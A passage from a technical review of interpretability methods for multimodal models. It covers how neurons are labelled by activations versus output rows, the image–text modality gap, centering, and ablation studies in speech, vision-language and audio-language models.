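The researchers did not try to read the keys. In a language model that uses the same word vectors for input and output, a key may also resemble words. An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs classes, so the class table is a poor guide to what a key detects. Early patch vectors also contain little information about classes. When the researchers blocked attention between patches, the share of patches for which the right class ranked first at the end fell from 61% to 0.1%.

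### Speech neurons found from their activations

A speech model trained without labels doesn't even have a class table. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, therefore labeled neurons only by what activates them. Their main model was MelHuBERT, which learned from 960 hours of recorded English without transcripts. The method has four steps:

1. In each frame, call the 1% of a layer's neurons with the largest absolute coefficients active.
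2. For each phone (a speech sound, such as "ah"), keep the neurons that are active in more than 1% of its frames, which is the average rate for all neurons.
3. For a group of phones, such as vowels, keep the neurons that pass step 2 for at least 80% of the group.
4. Discard neurons that also qualify for another group.

The three phone groups are vowels (15 phones), voiced consonants (15) and unvoiced consonants (9). For gender, the researchers compared phones spoken by men with those spoken by women, and for pitch they used three ranges, divided at about 129 and 180 Hz.

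Under step 4, a neuron can count as a vowel neuron even if it also passes for most of the voiced consonants. One that passes for 12 of the 15 vowels and 11 of the 15 voiced consonants qualifies, because 11 out of 15 is below 80%.

Removing the neurons gives better evidence. In a version of the model fine-tuned to recognize speakers, Lin and colleagues set the output rows of the male or female neurons to zero. The table shows the increase in the error rate, in percentage points:

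| Erased neurons | Male speakers | Female speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 22.4 | 2.2 |
| Female | 4.1 | 18.6 |

This is a double dissociation, so general damage to the model can't explain it. But the neurons may respond to pitch as much as to gender. The two sets overlapped considerably in the first layer, as expected, since men's voices are usually lower.

The labels also helped with pruning. The researchers removed about 80% of all feed-forward neurons and retrained the model. It performed better when they protected the neurons for phones, gender and pitch than when they kept the neurons with the largest weights.

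Zeroing a neuron's row tests the neuron without anyone interpreting the row, so this approach works for any kind of input. But it finds only properties that someone has already labeled in the recordings.

### Neurons that turn pictures into words

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studies a combination of two separately trained models. GPT-J is a language model with 6 billion parameters trained only on text, and BEIT is an image encoder trained without any text. A single linear layer, trained on captioned pictures, turns BEIT's output into 196 vectors that GPT-J receives in place of word embeddings. The combined model writes reasonable captions even though GPT-J's weights stayed fixed while the layer was trained.

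The linear layer might simply translate patches into word vectors. To check, the researchers found the five tokens nearest to each projected patch and used CLIPScore, an automatic measure, to rate how well they fit the picture. They also looked for neurons in GPT-J that contribute to the caption. For the first noun $c$ in a caption, with score $y_c$, they rated each neuron by

$$g_i = z_i\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z_i},$$

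where $z_i$ is the neuron's value before the activation function. They took the 100 highest-rated neurons for each picture and decoded their output rows with GPT-J's output table. About half of these rows had mostly English words among their top ten tokens, and the researchers kept only those.

| Text compared with the picture | CLIPScore |
|---|---|
| Tokens nearest to random vectors | 19.2 |
| Tokens nearest to the projected patches | 19.2 |
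| Top tokens of neurons chosen for a different picture | 21.7 |
| Top tokens of neurons chosen for this picture | 23.4 |
| The model's caption | 23.6 |

The projected image patches are no closer to relevant words than random vectors are, so the translation from image to words must happen inside GPT-J. The neurons' tokens fit the picture. Scoring only the best neuron for each picture makes these tokens look nearly as good as a caption, so the fair comparison is with the neurons chosen for a different picture.

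Neuron 2,019 in layer 14, for example, is active on patches that show horses, and the top tokens of its output row include "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Zeroing up to 6,400 of the neurons with the highest estimated effect on a noun, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the probability of that noun by 80% on average. Zeroing the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect. Some drop was likely given how the neurons were chosen, but the difference is still large.

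A neuron can therefore respond to images even though its output row looks purely textual. GPT-J learned the horse row from text alone, so the row's modality affinity would probably favor text even with a good set of averaged patch vectors for comparison. The label "text neuron" would correctly describe what the neuron writes but not what activates it in this setting.

### The modality gap

Affinity has another problem with images and sound, even as a description of the row itself. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and one for text. Its training pulls the vectors of matching pictures and captions together and pushes the others apart, so one might expect a photo of a dog to end up next to its caption. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found instead that image and text vectors occupy two separate regions. They define the modality gap as the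 difference between the average image vector and the average text vector:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i.$$

For 5,000 pictures with captions, $\Delta$ had a length of 0.82, which is large for vectors of length 1.

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to how the networks are initialized. Even with random weights, an encoder's vectors all point in roughly similar directions, and those directions differ between two encoders with different random weights. Training then preserves the separation. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to the training objective instead, because a gap appeared even in a simulation without these starting differences. On either account, the gap can arise without any difference in content.

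The gap also appears beyond CLIP's pictures and captions. *COMET* (2026) examines it in models that match sound with text. Shukor and Cord found separate regions for text and for image, video and audio inputs inside language models, and these regions persist from layer to layer.

A two-dimensional example shows what this does to affinity. Let the first coordinate stand for the region and the second for the content, with dogs positive and cats negative. The image vectors are $(3, 1)$ for a dog photo and $(3, -1)$ for a cat photo, and the text vectors are $(-3, 1)$ for "dog" and $(-3, -1)$ for "cat". With $k = 1$, three output rows have these affinities:

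| Output row | Content | Nearest image | Nearest text | Affinity | Affinity after centering each table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | dog | 0.89 | −0.45 | 1.34 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | cat | 0.89 | −0.45 | 1.34 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | dog | −0.45 | 0.89 | −1.34 | 0 |

Affinity depends only on the region, so two rows have the same affinity even though their content is opposite, and two rows with the same content have opposite affinities.

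### Whether centering repairs it

Subtracting each table's own mean turns both the image vectors and the text vectors into $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The row $(1, 1)$ then has a cosine of 0.71 with both the dog photo and the word "dog", which is useful for identifying the row's content. But the affinity is now zero for every possible row, so centering has removed the preference that affinity should measure.

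Centering works this well only because dogs and cats differ in the same direction in both tables. If the text vectors were $(-2.2, 0.6)$ and $(-3.8, -0.6)$ instead, their mean would still be $(-3, 0)$, but centering would give $(0.8, 0.6)$ for "dog" and $(-0.8, -0.6)$ for "cat". The cosine between the dog photo and "dog" would then be 0.6, and the row $(0, 1)$ would have an affinity of 0.4 even though it stands for dogs in both tables.

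Real embeddings look more like this second case. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) reports that centering reduced the gap between the image and text averages by 97%, from 0.686 to 0.020, but matching pairs had an average cosine distance of 0.685 after centering, a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) similarly found that equal means don't make the two distributions match.

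Centering can still be useful for applying a network trained only on text embeddings to other modalities, as *TextME* (2026) does. But when *TowerBridge* (2026) tested several forms of centering on 24 models, none improved any model's ability to match pictures with captions on COCO, a standard set of captioned photos. The likely reason, given in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), is that classification depends on how the scores rank, and a smaller average gap doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

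None of these tests involves output rows, but the same geometry applies to those rows. As with items and words, centering each table separately is a mistake when computing affinity. Two numbers would be more informative than one. The row's cosine with $\Delta$ measures the region, and the affinity after centering measures what remains.

The region may have very little effect on the model's performance. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) examined the vectors that enter the language model in Qwen2-Audio, which answers questions about sound. Five directions specific to sound held 97.6% of the variance, yet removing them improved the model's loss by 0.1%. Removing five directions aligned with text, which held 1.8% of the variance, made the loss 1.0% worse. A cosine between an output row and such vectors would mostly reflect directions that the model does not need.

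### Separate regions, shared weights

If images and text occupy different regions, they might also use different neurons. Shukor and Cord tested this in language models with frozen weights, mainly the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. For each dataset, they scored every weight by its size and the strength of its input, and kept the top 50% or 70%. They measured the overlap between two datasets as the number of weights kept for both divided by the number kept for either.

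The weights selected on two datasets of questions about images had an overlap of 0.69. The overlap between one of these datasets and a set of sound recordings was 0.67, and with plain captions it was 0.65. Some overlap is expected regardless of modality, because two random halves of the weights overlap by 0.33, two random 70% selections overlap by 0.54, and large weights rank high whatever the input is. The small drop in overlap when the modality changed is therefore better evidence that modalities share weights than the high overlap itself. When the researchers kept 70% of the weights, using those selected on another modality also reduced performance only slightly.

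The two-dimensional example shows how images and text can occupy separate regions and still share neurons. A ReLU neuron with the key $(0, 1)$ has a coefficient of 1 on both the dog photo and the word "dog", and 0 on both the cat photo and the word "cat". The key has no component in the direction that separates the regions, so the region doesn't affect the coefficient.

Shukor and Cord point out that their result does not rule out a small number of weights that serve only one modality. Several later studies looked for neurons that do this.

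### Neurons labeled by modality

Xu and colleagues recorded activations in LLaVA 1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures, on 23,000 pictures with descriptions. For each of its 352,256 neurons they took the 50 examples with the strongest activation. On a scale from 0 to 10, an example counted as visual if more than four patches exceeded 2, as text if more than two text tokens exceeded 3, and as multimodal if both held. These are the shares of neurons with over 80% of their examples in one class:

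| Label | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Text | 14.2% |
| Visual | 5.4% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% |
| Unknown (weak on both) | 5.7% |

Over two thirds of the neurons have no clear label, and the shares depend on the thresholds. Xu and colleagues also measured the output of the activation function, which in a gated layer like LLaVA's is only the gate's part of the coefficient. This measurement can't distinguish a neuron that writes strongly in the negative direction from one that writes strongly in the positive direction.

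GPT-4o described a sample of neurons, and the descriptions were tested on how well they predicted activations. For visual neurons the correlation was 0.16, against 0.14 when GPT-4o had seen random examples instead of those that activated the neuron most strongly, so the descriptions captured little. The only category of neurons removed was those classed as unknown, which made up 6.4% of all neurons. Removing them lowered accuracy on questions about pictures from 65.6% to 61.3%, while removing as many random neurons lowered it to 57.7%. This shows that weakly active neurons matter less than others, but not that visual neurons are needed for vision.

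Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *MINER*, labeled neurons by modality and then removed them in Qwen2-VL, which takes images and video, and in Qwen2-Audio. They scored each neuron separately on the tokens of each modality, using measures such as its average and largest activation, and set the top 2% to zero. The average result over several tests fell from 0.56 to 0.24 in Qwen2-VL and from 0.69 to 0.31 in Qwen2-Audio. On a test of reading text in images, removing a random 2% of neurons made almost no difference.

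Those two figures are the lowest of many. The researchers selected neurons with 15 combinations of datasets for Qwen2-VL, and the average score after removal ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. With all four datasets it was 0.46. In Qwen2-Audio, the score on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 0.40 to between 0.00 and 0.01. Guessing would give 0.25, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers. The main experiment also removed the neurons of all modalities together, so it shows that these neurons are important, but not that image neurons matter specifically for images.

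The effect of removing neurons depended heavily on the measure used to choose them. Removing neurons chosen by how often they were active barely lowered the score on the image-reading test (0.88 or 0.89 instead of 0.90 in most versions). Removing neurons chosen by an equal mix of average and largest activation lowered the score to 0.17 in one version.

*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) controls for content by triggering the same piece of knowledge with text, an image, or both. It ranks the neurons by their contribution in each case, so any difference between the text and image rankings can't be due to the subject matter.

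### A test with better controls

The first author of the speech study also led the most careful of these experiments. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, looked for neurons that respond to a property both in sound and in text. For "angry", for example, they used recordings of angry voices and sentences such as "The speaker feels angry". If $\mu(c)$ is a neuron's average coefficient for label $c$, its distinctiveness is

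$$s(c) = \mu(c) - \text{average of } \mu(c') \text{ over the other labels } c'.$$

One method ranks all neurons by distinctiveness, once for sound and once for text, and keeps those near the top of both rankings. Averaging the coefficients for each label gives every label its own vector, and these vectors serve as a vocabulary. Because the ranking keeps only the highest values, it misses neurons that signal a label with a strongly negative coefficient.

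The researchers also tried cosine similarity between the full vectors of average coefficients, but it mostly missed the link between sound and text that the overlap between top neurons showed. For emotion, gender and language, whether the sound and text labels matched explained less than 2% of the variation in cosine similarity. It explained between 9% and 92% of the variation in top-neuron overlap, depending on the model and task.

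They then set growing numbers of these neurons to zero and noted when accuracy fell by more than 10%. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni, which has about 530,000 feed-forward neurons:

| Property | Neurons removed when its own accuracy falls | Neurons removed when other tasks suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | 1,745 | 36,014 |
| Emotion | 1,618 | 71,812 |
| Gender | 1,255 | 264,115 |
| Language | 3,817 | 107,461 |

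The pattern was the same in Audio Flamingo 3, but in DeSTA2.5-Audio it held for only two of the four properties. DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a transcript of any speech, which may reveal the language without these neurons. However, the transcript can't explain the model's result for animal sounds.

The researchers also amplified the chosen neurons by shifting their coefficients toward their average for text about happiness while the model processed silent audio. This could make Qwen2.5-Omni answer "happy" every time, compared with 20% of the time without the shift and at most 45% with random neurons. Across all models and labels, the chosen neurons worked clearly better than random ones in 42 of 72 cases.

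### Separate networks for each modality

A designer can build specialized neurons into a model instead of searching for them, as with the item expert for products. Results from image models suggest why this could help. *MWOP* (2026) removed feed-forward neurons separately for image tokens and text tokens, so a neuron could be off for one and on for the other. This preserved more performance than removing the same neurons for both, and the advantage grew as more neurons were removed.

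The model also needed fewer neurons for image tokens than for text tokens. With 40% of the neurons off for image tokens, it kept its full average performance, and turning off another 10% for text tokens lowered performance to 99.5% of that level. A separate network for images could therefore probably be smaller than the one for text. These results are consistent with the high overlap that Shukor and Cord found, because a neuron can be active on both kinds of token but important for only one.

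In a model with a separate feed-forward network for each modality, the routing already determines which modality activates a neuron. The neuron's output row is still worth reading, because a network that receives only images may output vectors that correspond to words.

### When the two kinds of label disagree

A label based on a neuron's activations and one based on its output row can disagree without either being wrong:

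| Neuron | Label from activations | Label from the output row |
|---|---|---|
| The horse neuron in GPT-J | Responds to images of horses | Text about horses |
| Key (0, 1) and output row (1, 1) in the example above | Responds to dogs in both modalities | Closer to images |
| A visual neuron in an early layer | Responds to image patches | Often unreadable |

Disagreement like that of the horse neuron should be common in models that take images but answer in text. These models have to turn visual information into text, and the neurons that do this must respond to images and write words. Calling them text neurons because of their affinity would hide their role in this conversion, which is their most interesting property.

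Labels from activations and labels from output rows are harder to compare because the two methods work best on neurons at different depths. Xu and colleagues found visual neurons mostly in the early and middle layers of LLaVA and multimodal ones in the late layers. Huang and colleagues also found most of their modality-specific neurons in early layers, where output rows are hardest to read. Activations are therefore more useful in early layers, and in late layers it makes sense to report both labels for each neuron.
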